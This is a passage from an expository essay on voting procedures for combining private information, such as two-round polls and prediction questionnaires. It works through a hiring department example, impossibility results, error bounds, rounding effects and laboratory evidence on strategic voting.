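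In a roll call, a contingent member's vote is final and must both inform later voters and count towards the result. Dekel and Piccione deliberately exclude straw votes, which do not count towards the result. In two-round voting, a member can report a favourable impression in the poll and still vote against the candidate in the binding round.

Roll calls also carry a risk of herding. Dekel and Piccione describe an equilibrium from earlier work in which voters follow their signals until one option is two votes ahead, after which everyone votes for the leader. The group may then decide based on a handful of impressions. This can't happen within the poll, because members vote before they see any totals. When contingent members move together in the binding round, they are responding to all 46 of their impressions.

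## Groups for which the guarantees fail

The theorems about ballots, questionnaires and polls assume much the same kind of group. Its members know how many of them are friendly, unfriendly and contingent, and all contingent members want A in H and R in L. Everyone receives a signal without effort, the signals are independent given the state, and the group chooses between only two alternatives. The department of 101 has these properties by construction, but a real group may lack any of them.

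### When nobody knows the size of the camps

Schoenebeck and Tao defend their assumption about the camps by noting that members of a department usually know who works in the candidate's subfield. Members of a larger group may know this only roughly. Misjudging the size of the friendly camp by six members would damage the questionnaire about as much as it would damage the poll.

Schoenebeck and Tao prove that no anonymous procedure can reliably infer the shares from the ballots in every group. A procedure is *anonymous* if its result depends only on how many people gave each answer, not on who gave it. Specifically, for some fixed τ above zero, no anonymous procedure can guarantee an accuracy above 1 − τ in an approximate strong equilibrium with tolerance τ where voters of the same type behave alike. Voters in this model still know the prior, the signal probabilities and how likely each combination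 of types is, but not which combination their group has.

The proof uses an example with a τ of 0.001 and a group of 300 voters. The group is equally likely to consist of 100 friendly and 200 contingent voters or of 300 contingent voters. State H has a prior probability of 2 per cent. In L every voter receives l, while in H each voter has a one in six chance of receiving h. The signal probabilities printed in the proof do not add up, but the calculations after them fit the values given here. Contingent voters have a majority in both versions of the group, so the right decision is always A in H and R in L.

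Now suppose the group is mixed and the state is L. All 200 contingent voters have received l. The 100 friendly voters pretend to be contingent. Each tosses a coin and acts as a contingent voter with signal h would if it lands heads, or as one with signal l would if it lands tails. The organiser then sees ballots from what look like 300 contingent voters, about 50 of them with signal h. An honest group of 300 contingent voters in state H would look almost the same.

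| | Mixed group in L, friendly voters lying | Contingent group in H, everyone honest |
|---|---|---|
| Apparent contingent voters | 300 | 300 |
| Expected number with signal h | 50 | 50 |
| Standard deviation of that number | 5.0 | 6.5 |
| What the majority wants | R | A |

Only the spread differs, and Schoenebeck and Tao calculate that in a large group this can change the probability of A by at most 12.3 percentage points. The situation in the right-hand column arises once in a hundred votes, so a procedure with an accuracy of 99.9 per cent must choose A there at least 90 per cent of the time. It must therefore choose A at least 77 per cent of the time in the left-hand column, where it would almost never choose A if the friendly voters were honest.

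The lie might hurt friendly voters in H, but H is so rare that their expected loss is small. In this example they value outcomes on a scale from 0 to 3, and their expected gain is at least 0.35. Schoenebeck and Tao report a gain of 0.76, which leaves out the value that friendly voters place on a rejection in L. Both figures are hundreds of times the tolerance.

Asking voters for their type doesn't help, since the friendly voters in the proof would lie about it too. Letting the procedure use randomness doesn't help either.

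The theorem rules out a guarantee that covers every group, but a particular group with unknown shares may still be safe from this trick. To make L look like H, the friendly voters have to raise the share of apparent h signals to the level that honest contingent voters would produce in H. In Schoenebeck and Tao's example, one friendly voter for every five contingent ones would be enough. With the department's signals, the trick would take at least as many friendly members as contingent ones, even if every friendly member claimed a favourable impression. The department has 25 friendly members and 46 contingent ones, so the trick would fail in a large group with the same proportions. The danger is greatest when h is rare in both states, because relatively few false claims can then make L look like H.

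The theorem probably still applies when a poll precedes the binding vote. A voter's plan in two-round voting consists of a poll vote for each signal and a binding vote for each combination of signal and possible poll total. Voters could submit these plans in writing, and the organiser could work out both rounds from them. Two-round voting is then an anonymous ballot with a long list of possible answers, and the impersonation argument applies to any such ballot. Neither Schoenebeck and Tao nor Han and colleagues draw this conclusion, but nothing in the proof seems to rule it out.

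### When good news turns some members against the proposal

Learning that a candidate is good makes nobody in the department less willing to hire them, but in other groups the same news can make some people more willing to support a proposal and others less. In *Aggregation of Antagonistic Contingent Preferences*, Deng, Tao and Wang return to the housing tax and add tenants to the example. Landlords want the tax only if it would raise rents (H), and tenants want it only if it would lower rents (L). There are no predetermined voters, so the informed majority decision is whatever the larger group would want if it knew the effect on rents.

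Suppose the landlords are the larger group, and residents receive signal h with probability 0.75 in H and 0.5 in L. The landlords' best strategy under majority rule is to vote R after l and to vote A with probability 0.8 after h. On average, 60 per cent of them vote A in H and 60 per cent vote R in L. No strategy raises both shares above 60 per cent.

With 90 landlords and 10 tenants, the landlords can expect 54 votes for the alternative they want in either state. In a large community with these proportions, the tenants can't change the result however they vote. With 80 landlords and 20 tenants, the landlords can expect only 48, and the two groups start to chase each other:

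- If the 20 tenants all vote R, R wins in H with about 52 votes, which is what tenants want there.
- The landlords respond by voting A whenever they receive h. They can now expect 60 votes for A in H and 40 in L, so they get their way in both states.
- The tenants switch to A, which then wins in L with about 60 votes.
- The landlords go back to voting A less often, and the tenants go back to R.

Deng, Tao and Wang prove that below a certain majority share this never settles down, so no approximate strong equilibrium with a small tolerance exists. To find the threshold, let M be the largest share of their own votes that the majority group can secure for the right alternative in both states. If h is the more common signal on average across the two states,

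M = P(h in H) / [P(h in H) + P(h in L)].

If l is more common, the same formula applies with l in place of h and the states swapped. The larger group needs more than half of all votes to come from its own members, so its share of the electorate must exceed 1/(2M). In the example, M is 0.6, so the landlords must make up more than five sixths of the community.

Above the threshold, every approximate strong equilibrium with a vanishing tolerance is accurate. Whatever the tenants do, some landlords can cancel out the tenants' votes while the rest secure the right decision. If the result were often wrong, the landlords would therefore have a reason to change their votes.

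A different procedure can lower the threshold. Deng, Tao and Wang adapt the questionnaire as follows:

1. Residents report whether they are landlords or tenants, which signal they received, and a cut-off for the share of l signals. The correct cut-off is P(l in L) / [P(l in L) + P(h in H)], which is 0.4 in the example.
2. The organiser takes the median of the reported cut-offs.
3. If the share of l reports is above the median, the organiser concludes that the state is L, and otherwise that it is H.
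4. The organiser chooses the alternative that the larger group wants in that state.

The smaller group can only lie about its signals, because it can't change which group is larger, and it can't move the median if the others all report the same number. If 84 per cent of residents are landlords and every tenant claims l, the share of l reports in H is 0.84 × 0.25 + 0.16, or 0.37. If every tenant claims h, the share in L is 0.84 × 0.5, or 0.42. The cut-off of 0.4 still separates the two states, but Schoenebeck and Tao's questionnaire might fail to, because its median prediction could be as low as 0.35 if the states are equally likely.

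Honest reports are stable in this procedure if the larger group's share exceeds 1/(1 + Δ), where Δ is the difference between P(h in H) and P(h in L). Here Δ is 0.25, so the landlords' share must exceed 80 per cent instead of 83.

| P(h in H) | P(h in L) | Share needed, majority vote | Share needed, adapted questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 72.2% | 66.7% |
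| 0.75 | 0.5 | 83.3% | 80.0% |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 87.5% | 83.3% |

The last row uses the department's signals. The adapted questionnaire helps a little when signals are biased, but both procedures need a lopsided electorate unless signals are very informative. The cut-off is also an unusual thing to ask people for. Deng, Tao and Wang suggest deriving it from residents' forecasts of the state and of one another's signals.

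They describe the lower threshold as optimal, but their impossibility theorems cover only signals that are equally reliable in both states, as in the first row. For such signals, ordinary majority voting already reaches the same threshold. With biased signals, some other procedure might work with a smaller majority.

Opposed voters can also share interests before they know the state. Deng, Tao and Wang describe two landlords and a tenant who all vote A after signal h and R after signal l. The landlords care five times as much about the result in state L as in state H, and the tenant cares five times as much about the result in H as in L. All three would gain if they ignored their signals and each voted A with probability one third. A would then lose more often in both states, which the landlords want in L and the tenant wants in H. Above the majority-vote threshold, no one can gain more than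 a negligible amount from such a bargain once the larger group uses its best strategy.

Many electorates would contain friendly and unfriendly voters as well as two opposed contingent groups. Deng, Tao and Wang leave that case open. An organiser can check for opposed contingent groups by asking whether anyone would turn against the proposal if they learned that it would work as intended.

### When learning takes effort

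Suppose the interview with the candidate takes an afternoon and members can skip it unnoticed. Under a quota of 58, a contingent member who skipped it and always voted A would lower the department's accuracy by only about 0.06 percentage points if everyone else attended. Few people would give up an afternoon to prevent so small a loss. But if all 46 contingent members skipped it and voted A, every candidate would get the job and accuracy would drop from 0.94 to 0.60.

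Camara, Immorlica and Lucier (2025), in *Eliciting Informed Preferences*, give three reasons why majority rule does a poor job of rewarding voters for learning. What a voter learns matters only if the vote is pivotal, which is unlikely in a large group. Even then, much of the benefit goes to other people, which the voter has no reason to take into account. Finally, voters who have learned only a little may not vote for what they think best, because they could infer something new from a tie among the others.

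They study a committee drawn at random from a large population, such as a citizens' assembly. Each member can find out, at some cost, how much a proposal would benefit them personally. Their remedy is majority rule with betting:

1. Before the vote, members predict what share of the others will vote for the proposal.
2. They then vote, and the majority normally decides. With a small probability, the organiser instead follows the vote of one member chosen at random.
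3. The organiser pays members for accurate predictions, using a *proper scoring rule*, a payment formula under which people expect to earn most by stating what they really believe.

Unlike on Schoenebeck and Tao's questionnaire, the predictions have no effect on the result.

Paying members to predict others' votes gets them to study their own interests because members' interests are often related. Suppose a measure would benefit 60 per cent of people in one state of the world and 40 per cent in the other, and the two states are equally likely. If the other members learn their own interests and vote accordingly, the measure will get about 60 or 40 per cent of the vote. A member who finds out that they would benefit should then raise their forecast from 50 to 52 per cent. If the reward for a better forecast is large enough, members gain by finding out.

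Betting also removes the reason to vote dishonestly. Members who have learned how the proposal affects them have nothing more to infer from a tie, and members whose own interests are unrelated to the vote can't infer anything from one.

Camara and colleagues prove two guarantees for large committees. First, at least one equilibrium almost certainly reaches the best decision for the population. Second, every equilibrium does at least as well on average as choosing the alternative that looked better before anyone learned anything. The second guarantee is a low standard, but ordinary majority rule can fail to meet it.

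The bad equilibria are a weakness. If everyone expects the others to learn nothing and vote for whatever looks better at the outset, the result is easy to predict and no one has a reason to study. In a related example about forecasting demand for a new product, Camara and colleagues find that the bad equilibrium disappears if people start with a little information about their own tastes.

The payments may also be impractical. Moving a forecast from 50 to 52 per cent barely improves it, so the reward has to vary a lot with accuracy. If the reward falls in proportion to the squared error, getting members in the example to do $10 worth of study means paying them about $200 more when the vote goes the way they leaned than when it doesn't. Because the organiser doesn't know what learning costs, the payments in the theorem can grow without limit as the committee grows. There are no results for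 small committees or fixed budgets.

Camara and colleagues also have a different aim, which is to maximise the population's average benefit. This can conflict with the majority's wish if a minority has much more at stake. In the simple version described here, the two aims coincide because everyone has the same amount at stake and members learn either everything about their own interests or nothing. Without these assumptions, the procedure involves buying votes, which many groups would reject.

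For the department, the main obstacle is the assumption that members can discover their own interests if they make the effort. A contingent member's interest depends on whether the candidate is good, and an interview can't settle that. Schoenebeck and Tao's questionnaire doesn't need this assumption, as Camara and colleagues point out, but it assumes that the interviews take place. Neither procedure has a guarantee for a hiring vote in which interviews both take effort and are inconclusive, though a department can at least require members to do them.

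### Three or more alternatives

With three finalists there may be no informed majority decision to aim for. Suppose everybody knows exactly how good X, Y and Z are, and the 101 members rank them as follows:

| Members | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | X | Y | Z |
| 33 | Y | Z | X |
| 34 | Z | X | Y |

A majority of 68 prefers X to Y, 67 prefer Y to Z, and 67 prefer Z to X. A series of two-way votes doesn't solve the problem, because the order of the votes decides the winner. If X faces Y first, Z gets the job, but if Y faces Z first, X gets it.

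The proofs for two alternatives don't carry over to three finalists, even if one finalist would beat each of the others. The arguments about incentives for all three families of procedures rely on friendly and unfriendly members wanting opposite results, so that one camp's substantial gain is the other's loss. With three finalists, a camp devoted to X and another devoted to Y may both rank Z last, and they can then gain together by lying to keep Z out.

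Two-round voting also relies on there being only two alternatives in the binding vote, where the contingent members can together decide the outcome because neither camp has a majority. With three alternatives, the vote might split 41, 30 and 30, and the rule would need a way to choose a winner without a majority. The questionnaire can no longer use a median or its simple comparison of reports with predictions.

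The number of voter types also grows quickly. With two alternatives and two states there are four: friendly, unfriendly and two opposed contingent types. With three alternatives and two states there are 36, since a voter can have any of six rankings in each state.

It is an open question whether guarantees like those for two alternatives are possible for three. Deng, Tao and Wang infer from the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem that strategic voters can't meaningfully aggregate their preferences over three alternatives, even when the state doesn't matter to them, but this seems too strong. The theorem shows that some voter would sometimes gain by lying. It doesn't show that the gain is large or that such situations are common, and the guarantees for two alternatives already tolerate small gains.

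### When impressions share a source

All the accuracy proofs rely on Hoeffding's inequality or a similar bound, which requires independent signals. If something besides the candidate's quality influences everyone's impressions, the number of favourable impressions can be far from its expected value, however large the group is.

Suppose every member attends the same talk before the interviews. One poor candidate in four gives a dazzling talk and then makes a favourable impression on each member with probability 0.8, just like a good candidate. For the other poor candidates, the probability is about 0.53. The average for poor candidates is still 0.6, so an individual member's impression is as reliable as before. But even in a very large department, no procedure based on the impressions can tell a poor candidate who gave a dazzling talk from a good one, so accuracy can't exceed 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.75,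 or 0.90. In the department of 101, the accuracy of the quota of 58 would fall from 0.94 to about 0.87.

The guarantees about incentives also weaken, because they depend on a small probability of error. With an error probability of at least 0.10, the tolerance that Han and colleagues prove for two-round voting stays at 0.6 or more when outcomes are worth 0 or 1, so it is of little use in judging whether voters would want to deviate. The proof that the two camps can't both gain from a joint lie also depends on honest voting being almost always right.

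In other cases, the impressions contain enough information but the questionnaire still gives the wrong result. Suppose poor candidates impress each member with probability 0.6 as usual, but one good candidate in four has an off day and impresses each member with probability 0.65. For the other good candidates the probability is 0.85, which keeps the average at 0.8. A very large department could tell the three kinds apart by whether the share of favourable impressions was close to 60, 65 or 85 per cent. But contingent members who know about off days predict that 74 per cent of contingent members will have favourable impressions if their own is favourable, and 67 per cent if it is not. A good candidate on an off day gets 65 per cent, which is below both predictions, so the questionnaire rejects that candidate. Its accuracy is 0.85 however large the department is.

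The proof behind the questionnaire fails here because it assumes that each state produces a single expected share of favourable impressions and that all predictions fall between the two shares. An off day acts like a third state, so the remedy is the same as for groups with more than two states, which is to ask contingent members for a personal cut-off. They could name 62 per cent and get almost every decision right. Two-round voting would also work if members took off days into account when reading the poll. Otherwise they would expect a good candidate to impress 80 per cent of them and read 65 per cent as a sign of a poor one.

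Costinot and Kartik's theorem about the best voting rule allows for correlated signals, but the organiser has to know how the signals are correlated to find that rule. The organiser can also reduce the correlation by having members interview the candidate separately and ask different questions, instead of relying on one talk or one set of references.

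## How many voters are needed and how much error is tolerable

A theorem about growing groups doesn't tell 101 people whether there are enough of them. Schoenebeck and Tao also prove a bound that holds at every size. If everyone answers their questionnaire honestly, the probability of a wrong decision is at most

2 exp(−2c²N),

where N is the number of contingent members and c measures how easily the answers separate the two states. In the department, the honest predictions of 0.686 and 0.733 lie between the true shares of 0.600 and 0.800, which leaves gaps of 0.086, 0.048 and 0.067. Schoenebeck and Tao set c at a third of the smallest gap, which is about 0.016.

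With 46 contingent members the bound is 1.95. Since no probability exceeds 1, this is no information at all. The bound halves only once for every 1,376 additional contingent members, and it falls below 5 per cent at about 7,300, in a department of some 16,000. The actual error, calculated from the binomial distribution, is far smaller:

| Contingent members | Whole group | Proven bound | Bound using the full gaps | Exact error |
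|---|---|---|---|---|
| 46 | 101 | 1.95 | 0.60 | 0.083 |
| 460 | 1,010 | 1.59 | 0.011 | 0.0002 |
| 7,321 | about 16,000 | 0.05 | almost 0 | almost 0 |

Much of the difference comes from the choice of c. The smallest gap is between the two predictions, but the proof of accuracy uses only the gaps between the predictions and the true shares, and it uses the whole of each gap, not a third. The fourth column repeats the argument with 0.067 for state H and 0.086 for state L, and weights the results by the prior. The weighted result falls below 5 per cent at about 290 contingent members.

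For the poll, Han and colleagues bound the error in each state by exp(−2δ²n), though the exponent in their appendix lacks its minus sign. Here n is the size of the whole group, and δ is the distance from the cut-off to the nearer expected total, divided by n. In the department, δ is about 0.045 and the bound is 0.67, while the exact error is 0.064. With 1,010 members, the bound is 0.024 and the exact error is about one in a million.

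The bound on incentives is looser still. Schoenebeck and Tao's model needs at least four levels of value, say 0 to 3, because friendly members must rank all four combinations of state and outcome. On that scale their tolerance ε is 30 exp(−2c²N), or about 29 for the department, even though nobody can gain more than 3. Using the exact probability of error in the same proof lowers ε to 1.7, which is still more than half the scale. The same calculation gives 0.004 with 1,010 members. All 46 contingent members of the department together could raise the accuracy only from 0.92 to 0.94 by misreporting their predictions, so their incentive to do so is much smaller than 1.7, although the proof can't establish this.

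With the best possible cut-off and the department's signals, about 55 contingent members reduce the error to 5 per cent, and about 110 reduce it to 1 per cent. In the department's proportions, this means total group sizes of about 120 and 240. The questionnaire's cut-off is slightly too high, so reaching the same error levels with it takes about 80 and 170 contingent members, or groups of about 175 and 375.

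### Groups of twenty

Schoenebeck and Tao remark that their procedure suits small groups because its failure probability is exponentially small in the number of voters. That doesn't follow, because an exponential with a tiny coefficient in the exponent stays large until there are many voters. Their conclusion is reasonable for a group of 101 because the exact error is small, a reason they don't give, but it is much less convincing for a group of 20.

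For the 20 voters from *The Art of Two-Round Voting*, of whom nine are contingent, the questionnaire has an accuracy of 0.75, about the same as the poll's 0.76. Accepting every candidate would score 0.60, and a single contingent member deciding on one impression would score 0.64. The accuracies are low mainly because nine noisy impressions, biased in the same direction, don't contain much information. Even someone who saw all 20 impressions would score only 0.85.

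Clearer signals help the poll a great deal here and the questionnaire rather less. Suppose good candidates impress 80 per cent of members and poor ones only 20 per cent, with the same 20 voters and the same prior. Calculated accuracies are then:

- 0.98 for two-round voting;
- 0.95 for an ordinary majority ballot;
- 0.84 for the questionnaire, if the organiser averages the two middle predictions.

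The questionnaire comes last because a favourable impression is now strong evidence for H. A member who has one predicts that 71 per cent of contingent members will have one too. When most members have favourable impressions, 71 per cent becomes the median prediction, and A needs seven favourable impressions out of nine. The best threshold would have been five. A good candidate gets 7.2 on average, so many good candidates fall just short of seven. In the department of 101, the same signals would give the questionnaire an accuracy of 0.96 and the plain ballot more than 0.99. A small committee with no reason to suspect biased signals should do better with a plain ballot than with the questionnaire.

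### How far the cut-off can move

With the original signals, a cut-off between about 52 and 61 per cent of favourable reports is safe in a large group. How large an error is tolerable depends on where the honest cut-off starts.

If members predict honestly, the questionnaire's cut-off is 58 per cent. Their predictions can be six points too low, but only three points too high, before the cut-off leaves the safe range. The sincere cut-off in the poll and the ideal quota are both close to 56.5 per cent, which leaves a margin of about four and a half points on either side.

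In a department of 101, a cut-off can do harm even within the range. On the questionnaire, a median of 55, 56, 57 or 58 per cent keeps the figure at 0.91 or better, but a median of 59 lowers it to 0.88 and one of 60 to 0.81. Whole percentages are therefore precise enough.

### Round numbers

People asked for a percentage often answer in multiples of five or ten, though. If the department's members all round their honest predictions to the nearest 5 per cent, 58 becomes 60 and 56 becomes 55. The median is then 60 per cent whenever the count is close, so A needs 61 reports, and accuracy falls from 0.92 to 0.81. Almost all the additional errors are rejections of good candidates, who get the job only 69 per cent of the time. Rounding to the nearest 10 has the same effect.

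If every contingent member answers 50 per cent, A needs 51 reports. The questionnaire then becomes an ordinary majority ballot with an accuracy of 0.70.

Rounding of this kind is common. The working paper *Tail and Center Rounding of Probabilistic Expectations* reports that answers bunch at multiples of 5 and 10 per cent in the US Health and Retirement Study, which asks people how likely various future events are. In the version published in 2022, Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari report that about half of respondents round less near 0 and 100 than in the middle of the scale, while only about 5 per cent do the opposite. The department's 56 and 58 are in the middle, where rounding is coarsest. Respondents' rounding habits were also quite stable between survey waves, so asking the same members again would probably not help.

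The form of the answer may matter more than the wording of the question. Honda, Kagawa and Shirasuna (2022), in *On the round number bias and wisdom of crowds*, asked 1,805 people in Japan to estimate quantities such as the number of dots in a picture or the height of Mont Blanc. People who typed a number gave a round one for about half of the questions, while those who marked a point on a scale rarely did. In simulations that averaged the answers, rounding reduced accuracy most in small groups. In large groups it could raise or lower accuracy, depending on whether the correct answer was near a round number.

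Honda and colleagues recommend a scale as an easy remedy for rounding, and it seems worth using on this ballot. Their simulations used means, but rounding, if anything, affects a median more. The mean of many rounded answers can fall between the round numbers, whereas the median of an odd number of answers is always one of those answers. If most people say 60, the median is 60. However, nobody in these experiments was predicting colleagues' votes, so we can only guess how well the remedy would work here.

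### The same mistakes in a poll or a quota

Members who vote after a poll can also misplace their cut-off, as can a designer who sets a quota for a single ballot. The table gives calculated accuracies for groups of 20, 101 and 1,010. The poll and the quota share columns because a given cut-off produces the same winner in both. In the poll calculations, all the contingent members make the same mistake.

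| Mistake | Questionnaire, 20 | Questionnaire, 101 | Questionnaire, 1,010 | Poll or quota, 20 | Poll or quota, 101 | Poll or quota, 1,010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 0.92 | >0.99 | 0.76 | 0.94 | >0.99 |
| Rounding to the nearest 5 per cent | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.91 | >0.99 |
| Using 50 per cent (same as a plain majority ballot) | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
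| Using the total expected for a good candidate | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| Thinking the friendly camp 5 points smaller than it is | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Thinking the friendly camp 5 points larger than it is | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.54 |

In the last two rows, people think the unfriendly camp is larger or smaller by the same amount, so they have the number of contingent members right.

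Rounding does little harm to the poll and the quota, partly by luck. Their ideal cut-off of 56.5 per cent rounds down to 55, well inside the safe range, while the questionnaire's 58 rounds up to 60, near the edge. With other signals, rounding could easily harm the poll and the quota more than the questionnaire.

A larger group corrects some of these mistakes and makes others worse. A median of 60 per cent is still below the 61 per cent that a good candidate can expect, so the candidate passes it more reliably as the group grows. A cut-off of 50 per cent is below what even a poor candidate can expect, so a larger group makes the wrong decision more certain. Overestimating the friendly camp by five points harms the questionnaire most, because its cut-off rises to 63 per cent. With 1,010 members its accuracy is then 0.41, hardly better than rejecting everyone. Underestimating the camp does less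 harm to the questionnaire than to the poll, because the questionnaire's cut-off starts out higher and falls only to 53 per cent, which is still inside the range. An organiser who doubts the members' knowledge of the camps therefore can't solve the problem by inviting more people.

Mistakes that members don't share are much less dangerous. On the questionnaire, as many as 25 of the 46 contingent members could answer 50 per cent and the median would still be an honest answer of 56 or 58. Similarly, 20 could answer 100 per cent without pushing it above 58. In two-round voting, 25 contingent members who back the leader of the poll can't change the result if the others use the right cut-off. But when a designer sets a quota, one person's error of five votes becomes the rule for everybody, although that person can take time over the calculation and have someone check it.

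### Repeating the check for another group

The expected margin alone doesn't determine whether a group is large enough. In an example from *The Wisdom of Strategic Voting*, Han and colleagues consider a strategy that gives A an expected 62 per cent of the vote in state H, with a quota of 60 per cent. This two-point margin is enough for a guarantee in the limit, but by calculation about 450 voters are needed to bring the error in H down to 5 per cent. With 20 voters, A would fail in H about one time in five.

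An exact check takes a few minutes in a spreadsheet. The inputs are the number of friendly members F, the number of contingent members C, the prior, and the probabilities of a favourable signal in H and in L.

1. Find the smallest number of favourable reports or votes with which A wins. On the questionnaire, this is the first whole number above the median prediction multiplied by the size of the group. In the poll, it is the sincere cut-off rounded up.
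2. Subtract F. The result, k, is the number of favourable signals that A needs from the contingent members.
3. Calculate the probability of at least k favourable signals in H, which is 1 − BINOM.DIST(k − 1, C, P(h in H), TRUE) in most spreadsheets.
4. Calculate the probability of fewer than k in L, which is BINOM.DIST(k − 1, C, P(h in L), TRUE).
5. Multiply each by the prior probability of its state and add them.

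For the department's questionnaire, where A needs 59 reports, k is 34 and the result is 0.92.

The organiser should then repeat the calculation with the cut-off a few reports higher and lower, with the true F a few members above or below the assumed value, and with P(h in L) five or ten percentage points higher. If accuracy falls sharply in any of these cases, the group is too small or its signals too similar for that procedure. The check assumes that signals are independent, that neither camp has a majority and that both camps always back their favourites.

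## How people and AI models behave under these procedures

The spreadsheet check assumes that members vote, predict and read a poll as the theory prescribes. Experimenters have tested people on parts of this, usually one task at a time: working out what a tie would reveal, predicting how others will answer, and deciding again after seeing other people's votes. None of these experiments tested people on Schoenebeck and Tao's questionnaire, or on two-round voting with signals as biased as the department's. The results for two-round voting with biased signals come from a simulation in which AI models cast the votes.

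### Working out what a tie would reveal

On an ordinary majority ballot, the department does well only if some contingent members vote R despite a favourable impression. Early experiments suggested that people can do this. In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000) gave groups a jury-like task with private signals that were right 70 per cent of the time. *The Dark Side of the Vote* (Morton and colleagues, 2019) reports that participants followed their signals in 94 per cent of votes under majority rule. When conviction had to be unanimous, participants voted to convict despite a signal of innocence, as the theory of strategic voting predicts.

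The verdicts fitted the theory less well. Feddersen and Pesendorfer had predicted that unanimous juries would convict more innocent defendants than majority juries, but in the experiment unanimous juries convicted fewer. Guarnaschelli and colleagues explain both findings with *quantal response equilibrium*, a model in which people usually choose the better option but sometimes make mistakes, especially when a mistake barely lowers their expected payoff. Under unanimity, one mistaken vote to acquit frees the defendant. The strategic jury of 12 convicts 14 per cent of innocent defendants and frees 37 per cent of guilty ones. If jurors who meant to convict voted to acquit by mistake 5 per cent of the time, it would convict about 7.5 per cent of innocent defendants and free 66 per cent of guilty ones.

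In *The Swing Voter's Curse in the Laboratory*, Battaglini, Morton and Palfrey (2010) studied elections in which some voters had useful information and others had none. An uninformed voter who wants the right decision should usually abstain and let the informed voters decide. If partisans favour one side, the uninformed voter should instead vote for the other side to cancel a partisan vote. Participants adjusted in this direction, though not completely, and overall results stayed close to the predictions.

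*Information Aggregation and Strategic Abstention in Large Laboratory Elections* found the same kind of balancing in larger groups, and more of it when the partisans were more unevenly split. However, decisions got worse as the imbalance grew, by significantly more than the theory predicts. The department's contingent members would face a harder task than these voters, because the members who always vote R must ignore an informative impression.

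In *Hypothetical Thinking and Information Extraction*, Esponda and Vespa (2012) point out that such votes don't prove that people reason about ties. A juror might vote to convict under unanimity just to avoid settling the verdict alone. Almost any vote also makes sense given some belief about how the others will vote. Esponda and Vespa therefore replaced the other voters with computers whose rules every participant knew.

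Each participant and two computers voted on whether a ball drawn from a jar of ten was red or blue, and the participant earned $2 if the majority was right. The participant knew how many balls of each colour were in the jar but did not see the one drawn. The computers saw it, and both voted Red if it was red. If it was blue, each voted Blue with a known probability, such as 0.9, and Red otherwise.

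The computers can split only if the ball is blue, and Red wins regardless if the ball is red, so the participant should vote Blue even if nine of the ten balls are red. Working this out takes no arithmetic or guesswork about other people. Yet 79 per cent of participants failed to vote strategically without feedback, and 50 per cent still failed with detailed feedback after each round. Hints about when a vote matters did not eliminate the mistake either. The published version, *Hypothetical Thinking and Information Extraction in the Laboratory* (Esponda and Vespa, 2014), gives the range as 50 to 80 per cent.

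Other participants saw the computers' votes before casting their own, and only 22 per cent of them failed. When those who had succeeded then voted without seeing the computers' votes, 79 per cent failed. Esponda and Vespa conclude that people can learn from others' votes but struggle to when they have to imagine them.

The stakes may explain some of this difference. When the jar held more red balls than blue, voting Blue before seeing the computers' votes was worth at most 40 cents more per round on average than voting Red. After participants saw the computers split, it was worth $2 more. Similar failures occur outside voting. Esponda and Vespa describe a card-buying experiment by Charness and Levin (2009) in which about half of the participants offered too much, apparently because they didn't consider what it would mean if their offer succeeded.

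In *Essays in Experimental Economics*, Ward found more participants in jury games who voted as if they had reasoned about ties. They did so in several variants of the game but largely failed to in another, perhaps because the other players' strategies in it were counterintuitive.

If only some people reason this way, the accuracy of a single ballot depends on how many do. Suppose that 21 per cent of the department's contingent members, or ten of the 46, decide always to vote R and the rest follow their impressions. The accuracy is then 0.91, almost as good as with the best division of roles. If half of the 46 do so, as the results with feedback might suggest, A can get at most 48 votes, so the department rejects every candidate and its accuracy is 0.40. A quota of 58 avoids this problem because members don't need to reason this way.

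The experiment with visible votes gives some support to two-round voting, in which members respond to a published total and don't have to imagine a tie. But a poll is harder to interpret than the computers' votes. A split between the computers proved that the ball was blue, whereas 58 votes for a candidate only raise the probability that the candidate is good to 0.71.

### Predicting how others will answer

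Prelec and colleagues tested the surprisingly popular rule on 490 questions with two possible answers. They asked three groups of people about the 50 US state capitals, and asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, 80 general-knowledge questions. Dermatologists judged whether 80 skin lesions were benign or malignant. Art professionals and laypeople estimated the prices of 90 twentieth-century artworks, and the researchers scored each estimate as above or below $30,000.

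Across all questions, the rule made 21.3 per cent fewer errors than a majority vote. On questions where respondents also stated their confidence, it made 35.8 per cent fewer errors than a majority vote and 24.2 per cent fewer than a confidence-weighted vote. It also did best in every study on a measure that corrects for lucky guesses.

The rule cut errors by 48 per cent on state capitals but by only 14 per cent on general knowledge. For 81 per cent of the general-knowledge questions, the average prediction was between 40 and 60 per cent, compared with 22 per cent of the questions in the other studies. When the average prediction is that close to 50 per cent, the rule almost always picks the same answer as the majority.

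The artworks show most clearly how predictions can correct a bias that voters share. Expensive works are rare, so people who don't recognise a work sensibly guess that it is cheap. When everyone does this, the vote counts the same background knowledge many times. A typical professional put a $100,000 work in the correct half of the price range 30 per cent of the time, but a majority of the professionals did so only 10 per cent of the time. Under the surprisingly popular rule, the respondents' predictions lowered the share of votes needed for a verdict of "expensive" from 50 to about 25 per cent, without anyone having to work out the right figure.

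A small replication could easily miss the advantage of the surprisingly popular rule. In simulations by Prelec and colleagues, individuals were right 75 per cent of the time and majorities 86 per cent, while the rule was almost always right in large samples. But a study with 30 respondents and 50 questions would show a statistically significant advantage only 40 per cent of the time.

These results support the idea behind Schoenebeck and Tao's questionnaire more than the questionnaire itself. The respondents answered factual questions, whereas 55 of the department's 101 members want a particular outcome whatever the facts are. Prelec and colleagues also averaged the predictions, and the mistakes people are likely to make affect an average differently from a median.

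One such mistake is to answer 50 per cent because the question is too hard. Prelec and colleagues expect this to pull their rule towards the majority's answer without reversing the correction. If all 46 contingent members of the department answered 50, averaging all the entries on the questionnaire would still require 54 favourable reports and give an accuracy of 0.84. Using the median instead, the questionnaire would do no better than a plain majority ballot.

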